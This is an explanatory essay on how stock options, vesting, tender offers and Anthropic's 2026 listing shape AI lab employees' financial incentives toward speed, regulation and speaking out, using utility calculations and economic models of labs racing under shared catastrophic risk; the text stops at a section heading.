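# Equity Wealth and AI Researchers' Incentives on Speed and Safety

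## What AI lab employees own and when they can sell it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pay their staff partly in equity, which is ownership in the company held as shares, options to buy shares, or units that pay out like shares. The labs' valuations have risen so much that this equity has made thousands of researchers, engineers and office workers rich. Some of them help decide how soon to train the next model, how long to test it and what to tell the public about its dangers.

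Critics suspect that equity biases employees' decisions. An employee whose wealth rises with the share price has a reason to favour speed, oppose regulation that would cut into profits, and keep quiet about hazards that would frighten investors. Others argue that wealth makes employees more independent. Someone who will never need another salary can take risks that a colleague with a mortgage could not, such as resigning, talking to a journalist or paying for outside criticism. Both may be true, of different people or of one person at different times. The labs have noticed the problem. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly worries that AI workers are putting money before mission.

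How hard the money can push depends on what employees own and when they can turn it into cash.

### One grant, from hiring to sale

Suppose an engineer joins a private lab in January 2024 and her offer includes 48,000 stock options. Each option gives her the right to buy one share at a fixed price, called the strike price, which in her case is $3. If the share later trades at $83, each option is worth $80. If the share price drops below $3, the options are worth nothing.

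She gains ownership of the options gradually, through vesting, which usually takes four years at American technology companies. Normally nothing vests during the first year, a period called the cliff. When it ends, a quarter of the grant, 12,000 options, vests at once, and another 1,000 vest each month after that. If she leaves, she forfeits whatever has not yet vested, which during the first year is the whole grant. Labs that compete hard for staff have softened these terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was dropping its cliff altogether.

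Clawback is harsher than forfeiture because it takes back equity that has already vested, or the money from selling it. Companies usually reserve it for misconduct or misstated accounts. The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's departure agreements centred on a broader power over vested equity.

By November 2026 the engineer has 34,000 vested options. To exercise them, or turn them into shares, she must pay the strike price, which totals $102,000. She may also owe tax on the gain, even though she has not yet received any cash for the shares. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) explains that when a company stays private for years, its staff can owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it.

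Many companies grant restricted stock units instead of options as they grow. Each unit is a promise of one share when the unit vests, with no strike price to pay. A unit keeps some value as long as the share does, so it is less risky to hold than an option with a strike price close to the current share price. OpenAI used its own instrument, the profit participation unit, which entitled staff to a portion of future profits instead of a share. Its operating business was then a company under a non-profit parent, with a cap on what investors could earn. In practice, a profit participation unit was worth what outside investors would pay for it. OpenAI moved to ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025.

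Employees cannot easily sell any of this equity while the lab is private. The main way to sell is a tender offer, a company-arranged sale in which employees may sell a limited amount of stock to buyers the company chooses. A stock market listing opens a much larger market, but usually after a lock-up, a period in which insiders may sell little or nothing. The engineer's paper wealth is the market value of the equity she has not sold and perhaps cannot yet sell. At $83 a share, her vested options are worth $2.72 million on paper and her unvested ones another $1.12 million.

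### What Anthropic's staff hold

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its employees' combined stake was worth about $232 billion at that price, or an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 people, according to an estimate reported that day in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026).

The total is easy to rebuild. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, took two figures from the company's registration documents: about 1.8 billion stock options with an average strike price of $2.91, and just over 1.1 billion other equity awards. The sum then runs:

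- options: 1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) ≈ $144 billion
- other awards: 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $91 billion
- together: about $235 billion

So the $232 billion seems to cover outstanding awards and little else. Shares that employees already owned outright would come on top.

Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gave a much larger figure of $433 billion, under a headline about what staff had gained overnight. That figure uses the first day's closing price of $97.17 and includes the seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price, so all seven together held about $163 billion at the close. Without their stakes, the total is $270 billion, which matches Cameron's figure for the employees' awards at the same price. "Overnight" is also misleading, since investors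 had already valued the company at $900 billion in a private round earlier in the year. Fore also reports that the total fell to about $350 billion when the share price slipped to $88. That looks too low, since a 9 per cent fall in the price would leave over $390 billion.

A typical employee has much less than the average of $44 million. In *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*, Firoz (2026) reports estimates from Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies. About 5,100 employees held more than $1 million, about 2,800 more than $10 million and about 600 more than $100 million. If 2,800 of 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, the median is a little above $10 million, perhaps a quarter of the mean. The other 2,500 employees can hold at most about $23 billion in total, a tenth of all employee holdings. The top 600 hold at least $60 billion and probably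 far more.

The number of people above $100 million is uncertain. Hill estimated 598, not counting founders, from a model rather than the share register. CNBC reported at least 400, so the two figures do not strictly conflict.

The wealth gap between the richest employees and those in the middle comes mostly from when they were hired. Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*, and still had fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024. Hill's founder, Andrew Benson, told CNN that joining early mattered more financially than being senior, and that people hired in 2023 or 2024 could end up well ahead of senior staff hired in 2026. This complicates the question of incentives, because the people who now make the most important decisions may not be the ones with the most wealth.

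The average also includes some awards that probably belong to people who have left, which makes each current employee look richer. Benson thought that relatively few had left, so the distortion may be small. Unvested awards matter more. At least four-fifths of the staff joined after the end of 2024, and on a standard four-year schedule none of them would have vested half of their first grant by the day of the listing, so they would lose a good deal of their paper wealth by resigning. All of these figures are before tax.

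Even with every correction, wealth is spread unusually widely among Anthropic's staff. By Firoz's account, SpaceX's listing in June 2026 made millionaires of about one in five staff (4,400 of 22,000). At Anthropic the share was about 96 per cent.

### Why the first-day values differ

Reported valuations of the company on 19 November range from $1.27 trillion to more than $2 trillion. The share price moved that day, but most of the gap comes from differences in which shares were counted.

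Anthropic has 13.2 billion shares, which at $96 each are worth $1.27 trillion. Of these, 7.58 billion are Class A shares, which the public can buy, and 5.64 billion are Class N shares, held mostly by strategic business partners. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives both classes identical rights apart from voting and conversion, so a Class N share has the same claim on the company's value as a Class A share. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed the $1.27 trillion market value but listed only the Class A shares, which are worth $728 billion at that price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives a total of 13.4 billion shares because it includes 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

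The higher valuations are possible only if Anthropic has about 18 billion shares. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) valued the company at nearly $1.8 trillion, and the usual valuation at the offer price was $1.5 trillion.

| Value reported | Price per share | Shares that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.27 trillion (Google Finance, Cameron) | about $96 | 13.2 billion, Class A and Class N now in issue |
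| $1.5 trillion (Fore) | $83, the offer price | about 18 billion, fully diluted |
| nearly $1.8 trillion (Free Press Journal) | about $97, near the close | about 18 billion, fully diluted |
| over $2 trillion (Cameron) | $111.50 or more, soon after opening | about 18 billion, fully diluted |

A "fully diluted" count includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued through staff options, awards, and convertible notes, which are loans that turn into stock. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the notes as effectively converted already. The 18 billion figure is inferred from the reported values and may also include shares set aside for future grants.

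Cameron wrote that the company's value touched $2 trillion and cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close, which sounds like the loss of more than a third in an afternoon. The price had in fact dropped about 16 per cent, from a high of $115.10 to $97.17, and the rest of the apparent fall was a change of share count. For employees the fully diluted count is the one that matters, because it includes their own awards. On that basis they hold roughly a sixth of the company. (Employees other than the founders also receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no money.)

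### When they can sell

Anthropic let its employees sell sooner than most companies do. The customary lock-up is 180 days, and The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that the company had at one stage considered a longer one. American securities rules also impose a wait. According to the standard wording in *Shares eligible for future sale*, a model prospectus from the law firm Cooley, people who received stock under Rule 701, the usual exemption for staff shares in private companies, must wait until 90 days after the prospectus to sell. A company can let employees sell shares from its employee plans sooner by registering them on a Form S-8, which takes effect on filing.

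Anthropic instead let current and former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers sell up to 315 million Class A shares on the first day of trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the terms capped these sales at 10 per cent of the group's locked-up holdings. If 315 million is a tenth, those holdings total about 3.15 billion shares, options and awards. That is slightly more than the 2.9 billion awards in the registration documents, and the difference is presumably stock already owned outright.

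After the first day, employees' next large opening comes with the results for 2026, when Fore has a further 35 per cent of their stock becoming eligible for sale. MarketWatch gives the calendar for the company as a whole:

- 15 December 2026: 303 million shares
- 5 January 2027: 303 million
- 19 January: 353 million
- 2 February: 353 million
- the second full trading day after the full-year results: 1.7 billion

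The four dated batches include both Class A and Class N stock, so outside investors own at least part of them. More shares become available for sale after each later earnings report, roughly every two weeks, until the lock-up ends about a year after the listing.

If the engineer with 48,000 options had sold a tenth of her grant, or 4,800 shares, at the first day's close, she would have made about $450,000 after the strike price and before tax. The value of the other 90 per cent would still have depended on the share price. Nobody outside the company knows how many people took the chance to sell. Buyers and sellers traded 857 million shares that day, but the volume doesn't show who was selling.

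What they kept has swung about a good deal. The stock closed at $88.30 on 20 November, its second day, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, was soon asking whether it would go to $75 or even $50. Nine days later Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, was reporting the reverse. On 3 December the shares reached a record of $123.18, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gave a closing price of $119.68. (The article went out about three hours before the market shut, so that is better read as an afternoon price.)

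At $119.68 the same options and awards are worth about $340 billion, compared with $250 billion at the close on 20 November. The difference is about $17 million per employee in under two weeks, with most of it again going to the early hires. Someone with $10 million at the offer price had about $14 million. Exposure is how much a person's total wealth changes when their employer's value changes. An Anthropic employee with few other savings has nearly as much exposure as possible, and can reduce it only slightly until the results come out.

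### OpenAI's tender offers

OpenAI was still private at the start of December 2026, so its employees have had to rely on tender offers to sell their stock. Wilson, drawing on reporting by The Information, counts at least eight sales in five years, which brought employees more than $9 billion. In the biggest, in October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. OpenAI had reportedly authorised sales of more than $10 billion, so staff as a group chose to keep stock they could have sold. Some presumably expected a better price later, and others may have wanted to put off the tax.

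For scale, Wilson cites data from Carta, which keeps share registers for private companies. In that data, employees of private companies sold about $1.7 billion of stock in all of 2025. OpenAI's October sale alone was nearly four times as large, so it is evidently not in the Carta data.

In June 2026, as OpenAI filed draft papers for a listing, it began planning another tender. The price was to be based on the $730 billion valuation from its March funding round, which excludes the money investors put in during that round. Fortune (2026) gives $852 billion, which includes that money. Fortune also cited reports that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened in private sales between investors. Not every employee could sell at a price based on the last funding round's valuation.

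OpenAI's stock pay is very high even before any growth in value. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that it averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a staff of roughly 4,000. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $44 million, because it measures the cost of one year's stock pay, while Anthropic's measures awards built up over several years, at a price far above the one at which most of them were granted. Both figures are also means, which can hide large differences between early and recent employees. OpenAI had only 770 employees late in 2023, and people who were there by then have had much longer to gain.

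Anthropic held its first buyback later, in May 2025, after investors had valued it at $58 billion. It arranged another sale early in 2026, after a funding round that valued it at $350 billion. Anyone who sold in the first buyback missed a large gain. The company's value at the listing was about 26 times as high as at that buyback, although the price of a single share rose by less because Anthropic had issued new stock in between. Colleagues will have noticed, and they probably concluded that they should keep their shares.

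Tender offers therefore make it easier for staff both to act independently and to stay. Staff who sell shares keep that money even if the share price later falls. Wilson's article, written for personnel managers, presents the sales as a way to keep people who would otherwise grow tired of wealth they cannot spend.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind's researchers can be rich too, but their equity is stock in the parent company, Alphabet, which has traded publicly since 2004 (under the name Google until 2015). Once a stock unit vests, its holder can normally sell the share the same day, except during short periods around earnings when the company bars some staff from trading. Holders don't have to wait for a tender offer or a listing, and anyone who doesn't want the exposure to Alphabet can sell each batch as it vests and buy an index fund.

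Alphabet's share price also depends on much more than DeepMind. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and has a growing cloud business. Suppose DeepMind's work accounted for a tenth of Alphabet's value. Halving the value of that work would then lower Alphabet's share price by 5 per cent, whereas halving the value of Anthropic's models would lower Anthropic's by about half. DeepMind's staff still gain when AI does well, because Alphabet now puts it into nearly everything it sells, but no single model release or safety delay is likely to change their savings much.

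Meta's AI researchers are in a similar position. Their shares are liquid, and the value of those shares depends mainly on advertising, even though some researchers joined on very large individual packages. The staff of xAI, Elon Musk's lab, joined this group in 2026 when SpaceX absorbed the company. Their stock in a young AI firm became stock in a business that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. SpaceX's listing valued it at $1.77 trillion.

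In China, Alibaba's AI researchers work for a conglomerate, as DeepMind's do. But Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, do little besides build and sell AI models, so the value of their engineers' equity depends on that business much as an Anthropic employee's does, though the equity is worth less.

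## How much an employee's fortune depends on speed and light regulation

Suppose an employee of a frontier lab cares only about her own money and survival. Most employees care about more than that, but working out what she should want shows how far equity alone would push someone.

### What a delay, a rule and a halt would cost

Say she holds $10 million of equity, close to the middle holding at Anthropic, and $1 million of other assets. Ignore tax, and treat the equity as fully vested. Now consider three events:

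- The lab delays everything by three months. If investors want a return of 12 per cent a year, profits that arrive three months later are worth about 3 per cent less today.
- A new rule cuts the lab's value by 20 per cent.
- A permanent halt to development takes the lab's value to zero.

She loses $300,000 in the mildest case, $2 million under the rule and $10 million under the halt. These dollar figures understate how much the halt hurts her, because losing the last few million hurts more than losing the first few. Economists often correct for this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every halving of wealth hurts equally. The rule takes her from $11 million to $9 million, a loss of ln(11) − ln(9) = 0.20 units of utility. The halt takes her from $11 million to $1 million, a loss of ln(11) − ln(1) = 2.40 units. The halt is five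 times as bad as the rule in dollars and 12 times as bad in utility.

If she had already sold half of her stake, a halt would leave her with $6 million and a loss of 0.61 units, a quarter of the loss if she had sold nothing.

She has to weigh these losses against her own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Economists value survival by asking what a person would pay for a small cut in the risk of death. Someone who would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk values her life at $10 million, and American agencies use somewhat higher figures for the average citizen. Those figures are too low for someone this rich. With logarithmic utility, a life valued at V by a person with wealth W is worth V/W units. At $13 million, her life would be worth 1.2 units. Since a halt lowers her utility by 2.4 units, that figure would imply that she would rather die than live on $1 million. This section therefore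 assumes $50 million, which makes her life worth about 4.5 units.

If a measure removes a risk of death p and costs her L, she breaks even when a safe life with less money is as good as a risky one with more:

u(W − L) = (1 − p) × u(W), so p = [u(W) − u(W − L)] / u(W)

For the rule, p is 0.20 / 4.5, or 4.4 percentage points.

| Event | Loss in dollars | Loss in log utility | Cut in death risk that justifies it, by dollars | The same, by log utility |
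| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-month delay | $0.3 million | 0.03 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Rule costing 20 per cent | $2 million | 0.20 | 4 points | 4.4 points |
| Permanent halt | $10 million | 2.40 | 20 points | 53 points |

(If some risk would remain afterwards, the cuts she needs by the utility reckoning are a little smaller. If she values her life at $100 million, every threshold halves.)

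Suppose she thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing her. She should want the delay if it would remove a tenth of that risk, and the rule if it would remove nearly half. She should oppose the halt under the utility calculation, even if it made her perfectly safe. A colleague with the same stake who puts the risk at half a per cent should oppose all three. Whether an employee should support a measure therefore depends on both the size of her stake and her estimate of the danger, which is a matter of judgment on which experts disagree enormously.

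Delay could also endanger her by postponing cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. An American in her mid-thirties has roughly a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in a given year, so three months without those cures would raise her risk of death by at most 0.05 percentage points. That is small compared with the 0.6 points in the table, but for a 70-year-old equity holder the two would be about equal.

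### One employee's small influence

She can't order a delay or pass a law; at most she can make one more likely. Suppose that speaking up adds one ten-thousandth to the probability of the 20 per cent rule, and that the rule would cut her risk of death by 6 percentage points. The rule would be worth 6% × $50 million = $3 million to her and cost her $2 million. At one ten-thousandth of those amounts, her expected gain from speaking up is $300 and her expected loss is $200. Her small influence shrinks both equally, so it doesn't change which outcome she prefers.

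It does change what she'll pay to bring that outcome about. If q is her influence and c is the private cost of acting, self-interest tells her to act only when

q × (value of the added safety − loss on her equity) > c

The private cost is not multiplied by q. The engineer with 48,000 options would forfeit unvested equity worth $1.12 million at the offer price if she resigned in protest. The whole bracket is worth $1 million here, so she would lose more than she gained even if resigning made the rule certain. With an influence of one in ten thousand, she would give up $1.12 million for an expected gain of $100.

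So self-interest weighs heavily on an employee's decision to leave, where she bears the whole loss herself. It can also influence small acts, such as answering a survey, wording a risk report or deciding how hard to press a point in a meeting. She has almost nothing at stake in these, and habit, conscience or the wish to be liked can easily outweigh $100, but little else discourages her from favoring her own interests. Self-interest can shape her beliefs for the same reason. If she wrongly decides that the models are safe, her error barely changes the chance of a disaster, and the belief makes it easier to go to work. She can therefore easily fall into motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests, often without noticing.

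Employees have more power as a group. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic describes as "financially disinterested", can elect a majority of the company's directors. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School pointed out that if the trust and the company disagreed over holding back a model for a couple of months, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. Dissolving the trust would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. Voting in such a fight would require no sacrifice from an employee, so her financial stake could sway her vote.

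For a chief executive q is large, and the sums that look trivial for an engineer are then close to their full size.

### A lone delay and a common rule

The estimate that a three-month delay costs 3 per cent assumed that profits arrive late but are otherwise unchanged. This understates the loss to a lab that slows down alone. Suppose three equal labs are competing for one large market, and a delay cuts one lab's chance of winning from a third to a quarter. Its expected prize falls by 25 per cent, and a $10 million stake in it loses $2.5 million, more than it would under the 20 per cent rule. If all three labs delay equally, their chances of winning stay the same.

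The gap between these cases can be very large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs passing through a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. In the model, racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months, with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe.

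Those figures imply that a selfish shareholder should want the common rule. The chance that the stake survives rises from 25 to 96 per cent. Gan discounts later profits by 0.25 per cent a month, so the extra 51 months reduce the stake's value by only about 12 per cent. The combined effect is to more than triple the stake's expected value.

The labs race anyway because each considers only its own position. Each bears a third of the danger it adds but keeps all of any improvement in its odds of winning the prize. Near the racing speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of monthly risks over the whole period) by 0.083. Gan calculates that impatience for profits and the danger passed on to rivals together explain accepting only 0.0075 more hazard per month gained, so competition for the prize must explain the rest.

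Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from data, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. When the assumed risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces the race. The tripling therefore applies to people who already think the danger is very high. Someone who thinks it is low has much less to gain from waiting four extra years.

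Shared danger can restrain rivals even without regulation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that choose their speeds continuously while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The further capabilities run ahead of safety, the more likely a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the firms are level, both pause while capabilities are only a little ahead of safety, but they race once the gap passes a certain size. A shareholder could therefore favour pausing early on and racing later without any change in her values or the size of her stake.

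### The Chicago race model

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago, with Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University, built a model of how the number of competitors affects firms' choice between speed and safety. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between the two. Speed improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Safety makes disaster less likely but delays AGI. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

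In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving general AI if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected payoff is negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so because a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

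An invented example shows how firms can race to build a technology that they expect to leave even the winner worse off. Suppose the prize is worth 10, a catastrophe costs every firm 20, and the first general AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. The winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and each loser expects −0.4 × 20 = −8. Every firm would do better if nobody built the technology, because each would then get zero. But a firm that expects its rivals to go ahead is choosing between −2 and −8, so it races.

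*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, treating the race as an investment that firms can make at any time. It uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which firms invest despite an expected loss. One remedy it proposes is private liability, which would make firms more cautious about releasing systems that nobody had certified as safe.

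Above the critical market size, a rule that stopped every firm would leave shareholders better off, contrary to the usual assumption that regulation hurts them. Bueno de Mesquita concluded that firms may call for industry-wide rules because common limits relieve them of the pressure to cut safety. Amodei similarly argued that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A common rule may improve safety and also benefit staff financially, so a lab's support for it is poor evidence that its staff are putting safety before money.

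The researchers disagree somewhat about how rivals respond when one firm slows down. In the Chicago model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and their response depends on how the prize is structured. The more closely rivals match it, the less the first firm's shareholders lose from the delay.

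Regulation may also help incumbents by reducing the number of competitors. If a licensing law cut the prize by 20 per cent but drove out one of the three equal labs in the earlier example, each remaining lab's chance of winning would rise from one in three to one in two. Its expected value would change by a factor of 0.8 × (1/2) ÷ (1/3) = 1.2, so the $10 million stake would become $12 million. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable given this incentive, but a sincere supporter of the same law would gain just as much.

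Extra resources have mixed effects in the Chicago model as well. They always make general AI arrive sooner. Below the critical size they can also make it safer, because firms spend part of the money on safety, but above that size the effect on safety reverses. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would presumably benefit their shareholders.

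### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic presented speed as central to its value in its listing prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, who read it closely, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. He also concluded that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

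A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legislation to limit the same process. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. This proposal is compatible with the prospectus, since losing to rivals is a danger only if the rivals are free to go ahead. But an employee who believes the prospectus should expect her shares to lose value if Anthropic gives up self-improvement and OpenAI doesn't, which gives her a financial reason to oppose slowing down alone.

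Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though he gave no total there. The company's legal form at least permits such choices, because as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

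Anthropic also warned investors about political risks. The risks Mowshowitz discusses include public hostility, lawsuits and regulation, and NPR quotes a warning that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of its size. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

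Investors knew about the calls for a slowdown well before the listing. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recounts that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. The share sale in November still set a record. Perhaps investors thought a common slowdown would do the company little harm, or perhaps they thought it would never happen.

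### How the share price moved when Anthropic delayed a model

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, though they should have fallen if delay is costly to shareholders. They ended the day up 15.86 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45 per cent. A $10 million stake in Anthropic therefore grew by about $1.6 million that day.

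The rise can't be credited to the delay, because too much else was happening. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. On the Monday, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of the rise to that. The shares were also recovering from a sell-off connected with the turmoil around Nvidia's chief executive. They had touched $73.85 the week before, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which also mentions an optimistic note from an analyst published that Monday. They had already risen about 11 per cent on the Friday, before anyone announced a delay.

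Economists normally separate such influences with an event study. They estimate from months of past prices how a share usually moves with the market, subtract that from the day's return, and check whether the remainder is larger than ordinary noise. Anthropic had traded for only six days, so even its usual relation to the market was unknown. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the first-day rise came while American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

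The delay's effect on the share price was in any case too small to detect. At a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, pushing every profit back by six weeks would reduce the share's value by 1.4 per cent, and the price was moving by 10 per cent or more in a day. The loss may be much smaller, because research continues during the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. If profits slipped by the same two or three days, a $10 million stake would lose around $8,000. The 60 to 90 day waiting period, applied to every new model, would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If all the labs had to wait and profits slipped by the same amount, the same stake would lose $350,000 to $500,000.

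The price does rule out the possibility that investors saw the announcement as a disaster. If the delay had knocked 20 per cent off the company's value, the other news would have had to add about 45 per cent in a day to produce the actual rise.

The evidence on proposed laws is thinner still. No published estimate seems to isolate a bill's effect on the value of a frontier lab. Bills advance slowly and investors guess at their chances long before a vote, so the news rarely arrives on a single day. Amodei's announcement does not help either, because the essay that disclosed the delay also proposed the legislation. The closest available comparison is ordinary business news. When Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 45 per cent in the third quarter, Mowshowitz judged from prediction markets that the company had lost about 4 per cent of its value, or $400,000 on a $10 million stake. That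 is more than the three-month delay would cost the stake's holder if rivals waited too.

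## When unvested and vested equity tie people down or free them

An employee who thinks her lab is moving too fast can resign, criticise it publicly, or both. The cost to her depends on how much equity she has and how close it is to being cash.

### Four stages from grant to cash

Equity starts out unvested. It may vest before the holder can sell it. Once she can sell, she may hold it for a while before selling and spreading the money across other investments.

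| Stage | What leaving costs | What public criticism puts at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unvested | All of it | All of it, if the company dismisses her |
| Vested but unsaleable | Usually nothing, but options may need cash to exercise | The share price, and her place in future sales |
| Saleable but unsold | Nothing | The share price |
| Sold and diversified | Nothing | Nothing |

Unvested equity is the usual form of golden handcuffs, which is pay that discourages people from leaving because they would lose it. It also discourages them from criticizing their employer, because although the law protects some whistleblowers, a company can often fire a critic, who then loses as much as if she had resigned.

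Vested equity can still tie people down while a company is private, because the company decides who may sell and when. An employee who criticizes it may fear being left out of the next tender offer. Some companies have claimed wider powers over vested stock, as in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's departure agreements. Options are also hard to keep after resigning, because many American companies give leavers only about three months to exercise them. Suppose the lab of the engineer with 34,000 vested options had stayed private, with the shares still worth $83. To exercise her options after resigning, she would need $102,000 for the strike price and up to $1.1 million for tax, assuming a 40 per cent rate. In total, she could need nearly $1.2 million in cash for stock she could not sell.

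Once an employee can sell her shares, only their price matters. If she holds $10 million of stock and her warning knocks 2 per cent off the price, she loses $200,000. She can't always avoid this by selling first, because insider-trading law generally forbids employees to trade on important information that the public lacks. If she learns of a hidden danger, she may therefore have to disclose it before she can lawfully sell.

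Most employees have equity at several stages at once, and new staff have mostly unvested equity. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). On an even four-year schedule, an employee would have vested 19 per cent of a first grant after nine months, or nothing if there is a one-year cliff.

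### A grant that rises tenfold

Suppose a lab grants a researcher $1 million of stock, a quarter of which vests each year, and the share price rises tenfold in the first year. The grant is now worth $10 million. If she leaves at the end of that year, she keeps $2.5 million and forfeits $7.5 million.

The lab meant to pay her $250,000 a year in stock, but it is now paying her about $208,000 a month to stay. A colleague who joins that day in the same job, with a new $1 million grant, earns a tenth as much in stock. A tenfold rise is large but plausible, given how fast Anthropic's value grew in the 18 months before its listing.

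A rival lab that wants her badly enough can offer to replace the $7.5 million, but a university, newspaper or regulator can't. The prospect of losing that money therefore deters her more from taking a job in which she might scrutinise the industry than from joining a competitor.

If the price then stays flat, the amount she would forfeit by leaving shrinks each year and reaches zero after four years. But companies commonly give employees new stock grants. The amounts below are based on another $1 million grant each year and include the one she has just received.

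| End of year | Forfeited on leaving, first grant only | Forfeited with a new grant each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $7.5 million | $8.5 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $6.75 million |
| 3 | $2.5 million | $4.75 million |
| 4 | nothing | $2.5 million |

With yearly grants, she would always lose unvested equity by leaving. From the fourth year on, that loss would always be between $1.5 million and $2.5 million.

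Tax can tie her down further. If the first quarter of her grant is stock units that all vest at the end of the year, the US taxes the $2.5 million as ordinary pay. At a 40 per cent rate, she owes $1 million. If she can't sell and the price then drops by four-fifths, she is left with $500,000 of stock after paying $1 million in tax. Private companies often prevent this by making units vest only once the company goes public or is sold, but then the employee must also wait for that event.

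### Why people might wait for a date

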